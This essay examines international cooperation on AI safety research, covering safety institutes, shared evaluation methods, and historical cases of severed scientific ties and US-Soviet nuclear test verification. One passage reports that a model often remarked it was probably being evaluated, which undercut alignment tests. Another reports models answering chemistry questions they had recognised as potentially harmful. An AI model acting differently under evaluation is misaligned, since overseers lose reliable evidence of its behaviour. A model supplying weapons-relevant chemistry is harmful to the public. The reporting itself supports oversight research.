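# International cooperation on AI safety research and its effects on research progress and public assurance

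## How cooperation could affect research speed and public confidence

International cooperation on AI safety research means that governments, scientists and companies in different countries work together, or coordinate their separate work, to understand and reduce the dangers of AI systems. Ministers sign statements, government laboratories test the same model, scientists write joint reports, and occasionally several states fund one project. Supporters usually expect cooperation to speed up research and give the public better reason to believe a government that says it is managing the risks. Cooperation could achieve one without the other. For example, a joint test might reveal a serious flaw that no minister mentions in public, or a summit might reassure worried voters without producing any new research results.

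*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), an agenda with contributors from 13 countries, treats safety research as technical work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and divides it into four areas. Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers what builders do before release, such as filtering weapons-related material out of the training data. Control means watching a system in use and stepping in when it misbehaves. Societal resilience prepares everyone else for failures the other measures don't prevent, for instance by patching software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

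Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the earliest ones had three main functions (research, standards and cooperation), and that evaluations were part of all three. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. According to a summary by the study's publisher, a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), these first institutes had no regulatory powers, so one that discovered that a model helps people make poisons could not order the company to withdraw it.

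The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It has changed its name more than once, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*; developers often provide versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the models are capable of. One test, DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with CAISSI, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models on it. The models got roughly half the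 questions right, and they mostly kept answering even when they had recognised a question as potentially harmful.

Academics as well as institutes work together across borders. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese academics collaborate more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety, although most safety research still comes from Americans working without foreign co-authors. The two governments have cooperated much less than the academics have.

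### Coordination, collaboration and cooperation

People use these words loosely. The definitions of Bucknall and colleagues are handy because they turn on who does the work.

Coordination means that several parties acknowledge a shared view or agree on common goals, then pursue them separately. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), for example, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union reaffirmed a "shared intent" to steer AI towards good uses. The ministers recognised that each government would set up frameworks for managing risk in its own jurisdiction. They also planned to share best practices and test data "as appropriate", which lets each party decide what to share.

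Collaboration means that the parties do the work jointly. When the American and British institutes ran a joint safety testing exercise, that was collaboration.

Cooperation here includes both agreeing on shared practices and doing technical work together. The international network of safety institutes (the Network), which has ten members, does both. Its members agree on good practice that each can apply at home, and they have also run joint tests. A joint statement takes a few days to draft and cannot by itself reveal anything about a model. Joint tests can provide that information, but someone has to supply the staff, computing power and access.

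There are four main arguments for cooperation. First, many AI risks cross borders, so no government can manage them alone. Second, safety knowledge often gives little competitive advantage. Casper and colleagues compare it to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Third, joint work can reduce hostility between rivals and give each a stake in the other's standards. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) makes this argument for companies. Fourth, the public has more reason to believe a claim that an outsider has checked.

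There are four main arguments against cooperation. First, safety research can also make AI systems more capable, which may benefit a rival. Second, joint work can expose secrets or let a hostile partner plant a hidden weakness in shared tools. Third, international bodies are slow, and states bend them to their own interests. Fourth, joint declarations may reassure the public without making anything safer.

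### How it could speed research up, or slow it down

Shared methods are the most obvious way to save time. Two teams that test the same model with different prompts, tools or time limits may get different scores, and neither can tell how much its score reflects the model and how much the set-up. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the Network's first guidance document, which is meant to reduce this problem. The guidance covers how to choose a test for a stated purpose, which settings and scoring rules to hold constant, and how to bring out a model's best performance (elicitation). If testers in Singapore and Ottawa follow it, each can build on the other's results without first redoing them.

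Cooperation can also cut duplication. In an early joint exercise, the Network's members used two pieces of testing software, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore, so the other members did not each have to build their own. The saving came from sharing tools that already existed and had not come out of international cooperation.

Countries can also pool resources when a project needs more money or a wider range of skills than one country has. The International Space Station is the usual example. According to European Union guidance quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*, joint research is most likely to be beneficial when the partners bring complementary skills or assets. In AI safety, testing safeguards in different languages is an obvious candidate. The Network's members agreed in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that safeguards may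 work differently from one language to another. A Korean or Kenyan team is better placed than a British one to find out how.

Independent replication is the last way cooperation can speed up research. A second team that repeats a test from the published description can catch a mistake before others build on it. But replication is deliberate duplication, so it conflicts with the goal of saving money by avoiding duplicated work. If a group of institutes divides the work so that no two of them ever test the same thing, it will save money but lose its best means of catching errors.

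The most obvious drawback of cooperation is the need to negotiate, which can slow research. ITER, a fusion project funded jointly by rival powers, is nine years behind schedule, and Bucknall and colleagues note that private fusion companies are on track to overtake it. But not every delay in international work is due to cooperation, since national bodies also consult at length. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, allowed about 90 days for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra help an AI system gives its user.

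A group that decides by consensus may also end up with whatever its least willing member accepts. In a mild example from the Network's discussions, participants agreed that report templates could be useful but not on how flexible they should be. Such a compromise does little harm as long as members remain free to go further. It does more harm if the common text becomes the limit of what members do, or if governments use the drafting to push national interests in ways that weaken the science. Bucknall and colleagues raise this last danger for shared protocols generally.

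Secrecy rules hinder cooperation on the tests that governments most want to get right, those concerning biological, chemical and cyber weapons, because these are also the riskiest to publish. In a paper for the Network, the Canadian institute proposes being open about aims and methods while withholding dangerous datasets and the details of successful attacks on safeguards. That seems sensible, but it means that a partner may have to trust a result it cannot fully repeat. National rules may also require academics to check foreign colleagues against sanctions lists and their subject against export controls.

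The remaining drawback is that cooperation takes up staff time. Institutes have few people who can run a demanding evaluation, and these tend to be the people worth sending to a working group. The French institute has written advice for the Network on what evaluators should do first when time, computing power and expertise are short. By the same reasoning, a meeting is worth attending if it changes the work someone does afterward.

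### What a public assurance consists of

A public assurance is a government's statement that a risk is under control, together with the evidence it offers. For example, a minister might tell parliament that no chatbot on sale in the country gives a novice real help in making a chemical weapon. Engineers use "assurance" more narrowly, for the process of finding out whether a system performs as intended. A good public assurance has a claim, evidence for it, and a checker who is independent of whoever makes the claim.

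The claim has to be specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike "We take AI safety seriously", and the evidence has to support that exact claim rather than a similar one. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, recommends asking what exactly someone claims, what they tested, and why the test supports the claim. The minister would struggle to answer these questions, because a perfect record on 600 chemistry questions would provide little evidence about questions in other languages, models that nobody tested, or a patient user who spreads a request over fifty innocent-looking messages.

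The hardest part of checking a claim about AI safety is choosing who does it. More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators working within AI companies. It asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest, that no AI company own or govern them, and that no payment depend on their findings. The letter covers only companies, but a national institute checking a government's claim raises a similar concern about independence, because it may belong to the administration that made the claim. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) notes that some institutes are part of government departments and others are independent of government.

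In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from CAISSI, the American institute, to the White House. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House for comment. Such a move would weaken the case for treating the institute's measurements as an outside check on what the White House tells the public, though it would not make the measurements themselves wrong.

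A foreign or joint body could help with this in three ways. It could help define what counts as safe. The ministers in Seoul planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, and a government that has signed up to a common threshold cannot quietly redefine "safe" to fit the models it already has. The body could also add evidence from a second team with different languages and ways of thinking. Most importantly, it could provide a checker who does not work for the government, which is the hardest of the three for a government to provide for itself.

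Cooperation could also create false confidence, because the shared methods that make institutes' results comparable can lead them to make the same mistakes. If two institutes each have a one-in-five chance of missing a dangerous ability and their errors are independent, both will miss it one time in 25. If they share a test whose blind spot causes those misses, both will miss it one time in five, and the second institute's agreement will add confidence without reducing the chance of a miss.

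Some weaknesses in AI safety testing are currently shared by the whole field. Researchers told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that results often fail to predict how a system will behave outside the test. Models have also begun to recognise when they are being tested. When the testing organisation Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model frequently remarked that it was probably being evaluated. Apollo therefore concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence of alignment, meaning whether the model's real behaviour matches what its makers intend. A second country running the same tests would have had the same problem.

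The public cannot easily tell a strong check from a weak one. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of published evaluation reports, found that most leave out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Governments want public trust partly because they want people to use AI. DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a British government press release about the Network, calls public trust "vital to AI adoption". In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the British AI minister Kanishka Narayan likewise expected a shared understanding of AI to build trust and enable adoption. Wanting people to use AI is not sinister, but it gives a minister a motive to reassure them whether or not the evidence is good.

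### Why the effects are hard to measure

Papers are the easiest thing to count. Co-authorship figures show, for example, that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American safety researchers. These figures measure how much cooperation there is, not whether it made research faster. They can also omit useful work that may not count as a paper, such as a testing manual that saves ten institutes several months each.

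A better measure of research speed is the time it takes to turn a problem into a method others can use. The Network began in November 2024 and completed its first guidance document around July 2026, about twenty months later. Nobody knows whether the members would have been faster working separately. The document also builds on earlier NIST guidance, so some of the progress came from one country's work.

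The number of defects found and fixed comes closest to measuring what matters, but it can rise either because testers improved or because models got worse. To credit cooperation, one would need to show that the foreign partner found a defect the home team had missed and that the developer then fixed it. Surveys can track public trust, but a rise in trust is good only if the assurances were well supported. A more useful survey would measure whether people believe well-supported assurances more than weak ones.

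All four measures are hard to interpret because no one can observe what would have happened if the institutes had not cooperated. The countries that cooperate are mostly those that already had money, experts and an interest in the subject, so they would probably have done more research anyway. Countries outside the Network are also a poor comparison group because they can use its published guidance. Other changes happen at the same time. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outside evaluators in 2026 after a run of incidents, so any improvement in testing since then could come from that work as well as from the Network. The Network has only ten members, too few to separate these effects statistically.

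Published research has not established how much cooperation helps. Bucknall and colleagues examine the risks of cooperation area by area, but state that they did not set out to investigate its specific benefits. A better study could have two institutes test a model separately and record their findings before comparing them, which would show what the second team added. Historians can also study cases in which politics abruptly cut researchers off from foreign colleagues. These cases are the closest thing to an experiment because the researchers did not choose to stop collaborating.

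## What happened to research when scientific ties were cut

When politics suddenly cuts scientists off from foreign colleagues, economists can compare the scientists who had relied on them with those who had not. They have done this for the First World War and for the recent tensions between the United States and China.

### The First World War

After war broke out in 1914, scientists in the Allied countries (chiefly Britain, France and later the United States) lost touch with those in Germany, Austria-Hungary and the other Central Powers. When the war ended, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies, and they did not formally stop until 1926.

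In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger measured how much the First World War disrupted scientific exchange, partly from the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on incoming journals. Before the war, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s still about 100. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

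The economists also examined 35,126 papers from leading journals and calculated what share of each paper's recent references went to research from home, from friendly countries and from the enemy camp. After 1914, the enemy camp's share fell by 22 percentage points relative to the home share, which they estimate was a decline of about 85% from its pre-war level. It is more likely that scientists did not know what the other side had recently found than that they read enemy work and refused to cite it. Citations to enemy papers from before the war did not fall, and scientists who refused to cite the enemy would presumably have dropped those as well.

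To test whether this hurt research, Iaria and colleagues measured how much each group of scientists had depended on work from the enemy camp. They used references made between 1905 and 1913 to "frontier" papers, those that eventually ranked among the most cited 1% in their field. Among American biochemists, 32% of these references were to work from the enemy camp, mostly German, compared with 6% among American biologists. Both groups lived in the same country through the same war, so general wartime disruption would be unlikely to explain a larger fall in the biochemists' output.

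Output fell further among scientists who had relied more on frontier research from abroad. Economists followed 8,734 scientists who already held university posts by 1914. Their estimates imply that a group as dependent on foreign research as the American biochemists published about 33% fewer papers a year after 1914, compared with a less dependent group like the biologists. For Italian physicists, who were among the most dependent, the estimated loss was 55% compared with scientists who had relied only on frontier research from their own country.

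Iaria and colleagues measured breakthroughs in two ways. First, they took each Nobel Prize nominee's most cited paper before their last nomination as the work that had earned it. In a field as dependent on enemy research as American biochemistry, a scientist's yearly chance of publishing such a paper fell by about one in a thousand, which was roughly the whole of the pre-war chance. This estimate rests on only 234 nominees, so its direction is more trustworthy than its size. Second, they searched 2.5 million American patents for words that scientists had introduced in the titles of their papers, such as "magnetron". Scientists who had depended on enemy research introduced fewer new words, and fewer that inventors later used.

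Losing access to the best 1% of research did about twice as much harm as losing access to the best 3%. The output of scientists with above-average productivity also fell by far more papers than that of other scientists.

The main result held when Iaria and colleagues excluded chemists, many of whom had gone to work on poison gas, when they adjusted for each country's war deaths, and when they counted only papers in journals from a scientist's own side. Their evidence is less clear on whether relying on enemy countries was worse than relying on friendly ones. Scientists who had relied on friendly foreign countries seem to have lost about half as much, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no loss or a loss just as large.

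### The China Initiative

The American government launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage, and ended it in early 2022. Only a small share of the cases included espionage charges. Many involved researchers who had taken federal grants without disclosing Chinese posts or income. The Initiative made joint projects harder to fund and administer, and it scared researchers. In a 2021 survey of researchers at top American universities, 16% of those who had recently done research involving China said they had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly. The most common reason was that the Initiative made them want to keep their distance from Chinese colleagues.

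In *Scientific Isolation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) studied how this affected scientists in China. They compared 23,662 researchers who had relied heavily on American co-authors with 17,858 who had relied heavily on European ones. They measured reliance on Americans as the average share of American authors on a researcher's papers, weighted by citations. For example, if a chemist has one paper with 90 citations and a quarter of its authors American, and another with 10 citations and half of its authors American, her score is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.275. The average score was 0.03, and the study used researchers whose scores were in the top tenth.

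After 2018 the group with American ties found new co-authors about as easily as the group with European ties, but its new co-authors had weaker publication records, and its work declined much more in quality than in quantity. The number of papers fell by about 1%, an estimate barely distinguishable from zero. Citations fell by about 6%, and papers in the most cited 5% of journals fell by about 9%.

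These losses were larger than the number of missing American authors would suggest. If a paper has four authors who contribute equally, and one is American, losing the American should reduce output by a quarter of a paper. The estimated loss of top-journal papers was four times that, about what one would expect if the whole paper had never appeared.

The losses depended heavily on the American partner's role. In most laboratory sciences, the last author listed is the senior one, who supplies guidance and resources. Chinese researchers who had mainly relied on senior American coauthors published 23% fewer papers in top journals, while those who had relied on Americans listed in the middle saw almost no change. As in the First World War, the most productive researchers lost the most. Losses were also greater in fields that Americans dominated, where an equally good replacement is presumably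 harder to find.

The total loss to Chinese research is uncertain. The measured loss in the sample was about 355 top-journal papers a year, or 1% of the national total in 2017. Aghion and colleagues also roughly estimated the loss across all Chinese researchers at about 20%, or 60,000 top-journal papers in 2021 instead of 72,000. But they assumed that researchers with much weaker American ties were affected in proportion to those ties, and they attributed the entire fall in American co-authorship to the policy, even though the pandemic came in the same years. Even on the larger estimate, China's output of top papers kept growing.

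Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that Li and Wang, who used a similar design in 2024, found a considerably smaller effect. An earlier draft of their own paper, *Does Chinese research hinge on US co-authors?*, reported that the affected scientists had moved towards more basic research. In the 2025 version, the number of basic papers did not change, and the chance of publishing any in a given year fell slightly. It would be unwise to rely on either result about the direction of research.

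According to Aghion and colleagues, Ruixue Jia and co-authors found that American life scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues also had losses of similar size per person. More researchers were exposed in China, where about 146,000 had American collaborators in 2018, compared with about 99,000 in the United States who had Chinese ones.

### Access to results and working together

The First World War cut off journals, conferences, letters and visits all at once, so we cannot tell from it which mattered most. The case of the United States and China is more helpful because scientists in each country could still read most of what the other published.

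*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024), a working paper, used citations to study how much Chinese and American scientists read each other's work. It starts in 2016, when relations were already worsening, and uses British science as the comparison. After 2016 the share of references in Chinese papers that went to American work fell by 4 to 7%, and the share that went to recently published American work fell by 10 to 12%. American scientists went on citing Chinese work as before. The study found no statistically significant difference in how much Chinese scientists published between those who had built mainly on American research and those who had built mainly on British research.

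It would be too strong to conclude from this and the co-author study that losing a partner hurts research but losing touch with the partner's literature does not. Flynn and colleagues counted papers. Aghion and colleagues also found almost no change in the number of papers, but they did find harm in citations and top-journal publications, which a simple count would miss. The drop in citations to American work was also tiny compared with the 85% fall after 1914, and a large loss of access may do a lot of harm even if a small one does no visible harm.

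Still, the co-author study shows that access to foreign work is not enough to maintain research quality. The Chinese researchers in it could presumably read American papers after 2018 much as before, yet the quality of their own work fell. A senior partner can give help that a published paper can't, such as suggesting the right experiment or lending equipment.

### Who writes AI papers with whom

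Most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-authors, and China has been the most frequent partner on the rest since 2017. These figures, from Bucknall and colleagues, are complete only up to 2022, so they do not cover the years when governments began setting up safety institutes. A paper with co-authors from several foreign countries is counted once for each country, so adding up the countries' percentages would overstate how much of the work is international.

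The evidence on whether the world is splitting into blocs is better for AI research as a whole. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) analysed almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. Raw counts of joint papers can mislead because large countries have more foreign partners and more joint papers overall. In 2021, for example, French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italians, about 5% of Italy's international papers, and 52 with Tunisians, about 15% of Tunisia's. The study therefore compared collaboration between each pair of countries with what would be expected by chance, given how many foreign partners and joint papers each country had in total.

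By that standard, the United States and China have been growing apart since the 2000s. They wrote more papers together over time, but the number fell further below what their overall activity would predict, as did the number of citations between them. Britain and Germany grew closer to the United States and further from China, while India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the reverse. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel grew closer to both.

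Political rivalry does not explain all of the drift, which began long before the China Initiative. Gallo and colleagues found that the largest producers of AI research were mostly moving apart, including the leading countries of the European Union, even though countries such as France and Germany are not adversaries. Some of the gap may reflect how big research countries develop, with each becoming a hub for smaller neighbours.

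### How far the findings apply to AI safety

The First World War figures are a poor guide to what AI safety would lose today. AI researchers routinely post papers online before publication, so nobody has to wait 500 days for them to arrive by ship. Iaria and colleagues point out that papers are now easy to get and that the main difficulty is finding the important ones among millions. Foreign colleagues may well help with that, for example by recommending new papers. Losing this help could be one reason why Chinese scientists cited recent American work less after 2016, even though most of it was still available to them.

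The China Initiative is a closer match, but the evidence from it also has gaps. The fields with the heaviest losses included materials science, energy, pharmacology and chemical engineering, where a senior partner may provide a laboratory. The analysis of which co-authors mattered excluded computer science because papers in that field often list authors alphabetically. Some AI safety projects, such as a mathematical proof or a test on a small model, require less equipment than a chemist needs. Others require a lot of computing power or access to an unreleased model, and losing a well-placed partner could stop them. If the pattern from other sciences holds, American dominance of the field suggests that Chinese safety researchers would lose more from a break than Americans would.

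Much of the most advanced work also happens inside companies, and neither open posting nor academic co-authorship gives outsiders access to what a company keeps secret. Cutting university ties would therefore not change that secrecy. Companies also have cross-border ties. Bucknall and colleagues cite Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory that Bill Gates set up in China in 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. A paper from such a laboratory can look purely Chinese in co-authorship statistics even though an American company paid for the work.

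Those statistics may also cover less of the field than they used to. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined 106,622 papers from leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. It found that knowledge was spreading faster in all five subfields studied, which supports the idea that access has become easier. But in machine learning, the subfield closest to much safety work, collaboration with industry had shrunk.

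A break in scientific ties might harm the United States more through its effects on researchers who work there, or would have, than through the loss of foreign co-authors. Flynn and colleagues found that between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 15% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who did enter became 4% less likely to stay in the country afterwards. More of them went to other English-speaking countries. Ethnically Chinese scientists already working in the United States published 2 to 6% less than comparable colleagues, and the rate at which they stopped publishing rose by 7%. Co-authorship figures miss most of this because they classify authors by where they work. A researcher from Beijing with a post at an American university counts as American, so if she leaves or never comes, the share of papers with foreign co-authors may not change.

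None of these studies measured public confidence, but evidence from the First World War bears on how well scientists can check one another's work. After 1914, the titles of papers from the two camps became less alike, which suggests that scientists had begun to work on different problems. That variety should have made shared blind spots less likely. But scientists have to read each other's work to catch errors in it, and in 1917 they mostly could not read work from the other camp.

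Rebuilding ties also may not undo the damage done by cutting them. By 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before the war, and Germans were back at most international conferences. But the scientists who had depended on enemy research were still behind in 1930. If the current talks between Washington and Beijing lead to easier scientific contact, research could take years to benefit.

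## American and Soviet scientists checking each other's nuclear claims

Cold War nuclear testing offers better evidence about public assurance. In the 1980s the American government said publicly that the Soviet Union was probably breaking a treaty. Seismologists disputed the measurements behind the claim, and scientists from both countries eventually measured each other's explosions at the test sites.

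Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to a yield, or explosive energy, of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit had little to do with what anyone could measure. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that Nixon proposed 100 kilotons in Moscow, and his secretary of state raised it to 150 because the defence secretary insisted. Both governments said they kept to the limit after it took effect in 1976, but the American Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990.

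The treaty required each side to hand over the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area, which would have helped the other side interpret its seismic records. But this exchange was due only after ratification, and some senators opposed ratification because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. The data might have eased their doubts, but it did not arrive until June 1988. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, noted that the original treaty also gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported.

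### How the rock distorted the estimates

An underground explosion sends seismic waves through the Earth. Analysts measured the size of the first waves to arrive at many distant stations, corrected for distance, and averaged the results into a magnitude. They then converted the magnitude into a yield, using earlier explosions of known size. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

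The Americans worked out a and b from their own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. In both places the rock deep underground is hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is colder and absorbs less, so an explosion there had a higher magnitude than a Nevada explosion of the same yield. Seismologists call this difference the bias.

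Suppose the bias is 0.35 and b is 0.75. An analyst who uses the Nevada formula without correcting for the bias will attribute the extra 0.35 to a bigger bomb. That adds 0.35 ÷ 0.75, or 0.467, to the logarithm of the estimated yield, which multiplies the estimate by 10^0.467, or about 2.9. A legal 150-kiloton test would look like one of about 440 kilotons.

These values are realistic. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) cites a b of 0.75 for Semipalatinsk and 0.81 for Nevada. With the Nevada value, the same bias would inflate the estimate about 2.7 times. The American government classified the constants it used, so outsiders could not simply repeat its calculation.

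American scientists had good evidence of the bias without any Soviet help. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well, and the Nevada formula gave its yield as 300 kilotons. Seismologists could also estimate yields from Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock below. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, found that the Nevada formula gave yields three to four times as large as the surface waves did for 33 Soviet tests. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* had already confirmed a large bias.

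### The accusation of cheating

In 1976 the American Air Force began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately to Moscow after taking office in January 1977. That year the Air Force's scientific panel unanimously agreed that the estimates should be corrected for bias, but the government settled on a correction of 0.2 magnitude units, about half of what the seismic evidence suggested. Van der Vink and Paine explain this as caution, since a low correction made the Air Force less likely to miss a violation. Evernden and Marsh complain that the government never gave its reasons. If the true bias was 0.35, the correction left 0.15 unaccounted for, and a legal 150-kiloton test would still have looked like one of about 240 kilotons.

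From 1981 to 1990, American administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Officials also misdescribed the random error that remains in any measurement after a correction for bias. The government rated its seismic method as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and was just as likely to be measured above 600, so a country that wanted to cheat could not count on the error to make its tests look smaller.

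Seismologists could reduce the random error by combining different kinds of wave. If n independent methods are each accurate to a factor of two, together they are accurate to a factor of 2^(1/√n), which is 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. But adding stations that used the same Nevada formula would not remove the bias, just as a second AI safety institute using the same test as the first cannot find a flaw that the test misses. The best remedy was to calibrate the formula by recording an explosion of known yield at the Soviet site.

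By 1988 the evidence pointed away from large-scale cheating. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. American tests analyzed the same way exceeded it about as often. Some estimates above the limit were to be expected, because about half of the estimates for tests at exactly 150 kilotons should come out slightly high. Evernden and Marsh, however, found that five large Soviet tests averaged about 175 kilotons even with a correction of 0.45. They thought that the tests might have slightly exceeded the limit, or that the correction was still too small or the local rock unusual.

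Some of these sources have a stake in the argument. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that campaigned for a test ban. Testimony from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is therefore especially useful, because the lab designed American nuclear weapons and had no obvious motive to excuse Moscow. It told senators in 1987 that its statistical studies were consistent with Soviet compliance.

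### Measuring on Soviet soil

In May 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three temporary seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk site. Berger, Brune and colleagues report in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that a team from three American universities set up the first on 9 July. It was the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

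The stations could not settle the dispute immediately, because the Soviet Union had suspended nuclear tests in August 1985 and did not resume them until February 1987. But they let scientists study how waves travelled through the rock around the site. According to a research-grant abstract on Grantome, earlier regional data had come from Iran, Afghanistan and India, so the waves had crossed geologically active regions. The Soviet side also set off chemical explosions of known size nearby. One equivalent to about 10 tons of TNT showed up clearly on instruments 255 kilometres away.

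The project also showed that the Soviet government would accept American instruments on its territory. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 more. The White House rejected the idea, even as it criticised seismologists for having no hard data from the Soviet Union. A group of American universities made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy in 1988, and by 1993 it was running 11 stations across the former Soviet Union. A similar number of stations in the United States sent data in return.

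President Reagan preferred a different method, called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower a cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The government said this was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, but an error of one metre in the distance to the bomb could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

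Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed in December 1987 to try out the rival methods together. Specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked out the details in Geneva, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Each country would explode one device at its own site while scientists from both measured the yield. The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Nevada test cost $25 million and was held only to try out the methods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. An American participant told the newspaper that his side had never seen Soviet yields or geological data before.

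Van der Vink and Paine cite a *Washington Post* report that CORRTEX measured the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS said that Soviet seismologists had measured 140 kilotons, as planned. The State Department declared the test legal, and it may well have been, since a true yield of 140 kilotons was well within CORRTEX's margin of error. The result was still awkward for Washington, because American officials had been less willing to make such allowances when Soviet tests measured slightly high.

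After the second test, the White House announced that the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). The Office of Technology Assessment had estimated that seismic methods would be just as accurate once scientists had calibrated the Soviet site. Seismic methods could also help to detect secret tests, whereas CORRTEX works only if the host announces the explosion and lets someone drill a hole beside it. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that opponents of a complete test ban saw CORRTEX's limits as virtues because they would delay a ban.

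The public learned less than the two governments did, because the American government refused to release the yields of the Soviet test and of five earlier ones that Moscow had supplied. Van der Vink and Paine say that Moscow had given permission, although the evidence for this came partly from an NRDC employee's testimony. Outsiders could check some of the figures for themselves from 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions. Seismologists had suitable recordings from Norway for four of the more recent ones, and their measurements were all within 30% of the published yields. Ringdal (1989) also concluded that the Norwegian recordings could provide very accurate estimates.

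### Did the experiment bring about ratification?

In February 1990 the American government stopped alleging "likely" violations and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The two countries finished negotiating detailed verification rules, and on 25 September the Senate consented to the treaty unanimously. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) says the two countries had to agree on verification before they could ratify. Van der Vink and Paine are more cynical and think the Reagan and Bush administrations mainly wanted to keep testing and used doubts about measurement as an excuse. If so, the experiment may have mattered more because it made the excuse harder to use than because it persuaded anyone.

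The more serious objection is that the political thaw caused both the experiment and the treaty. Gorbachev came to power in 1985, suspended nuclear tests and let American scientists in. By the time the Senate voted, the Berlin Wall had fallen. In the Russian article *Советско-американский проект*, Amramina and Pilipenko argue that the scientists' demonstration also influenced the politics by getting stalled negotiations moving. The timing partly supports this, because the first station opened 17 months before the governments agreed on their own experiment. But the station would probably never have opened without the thaw, and the White House's rejection of more stations in 1987 suggests that good data was not enough to change its policy.

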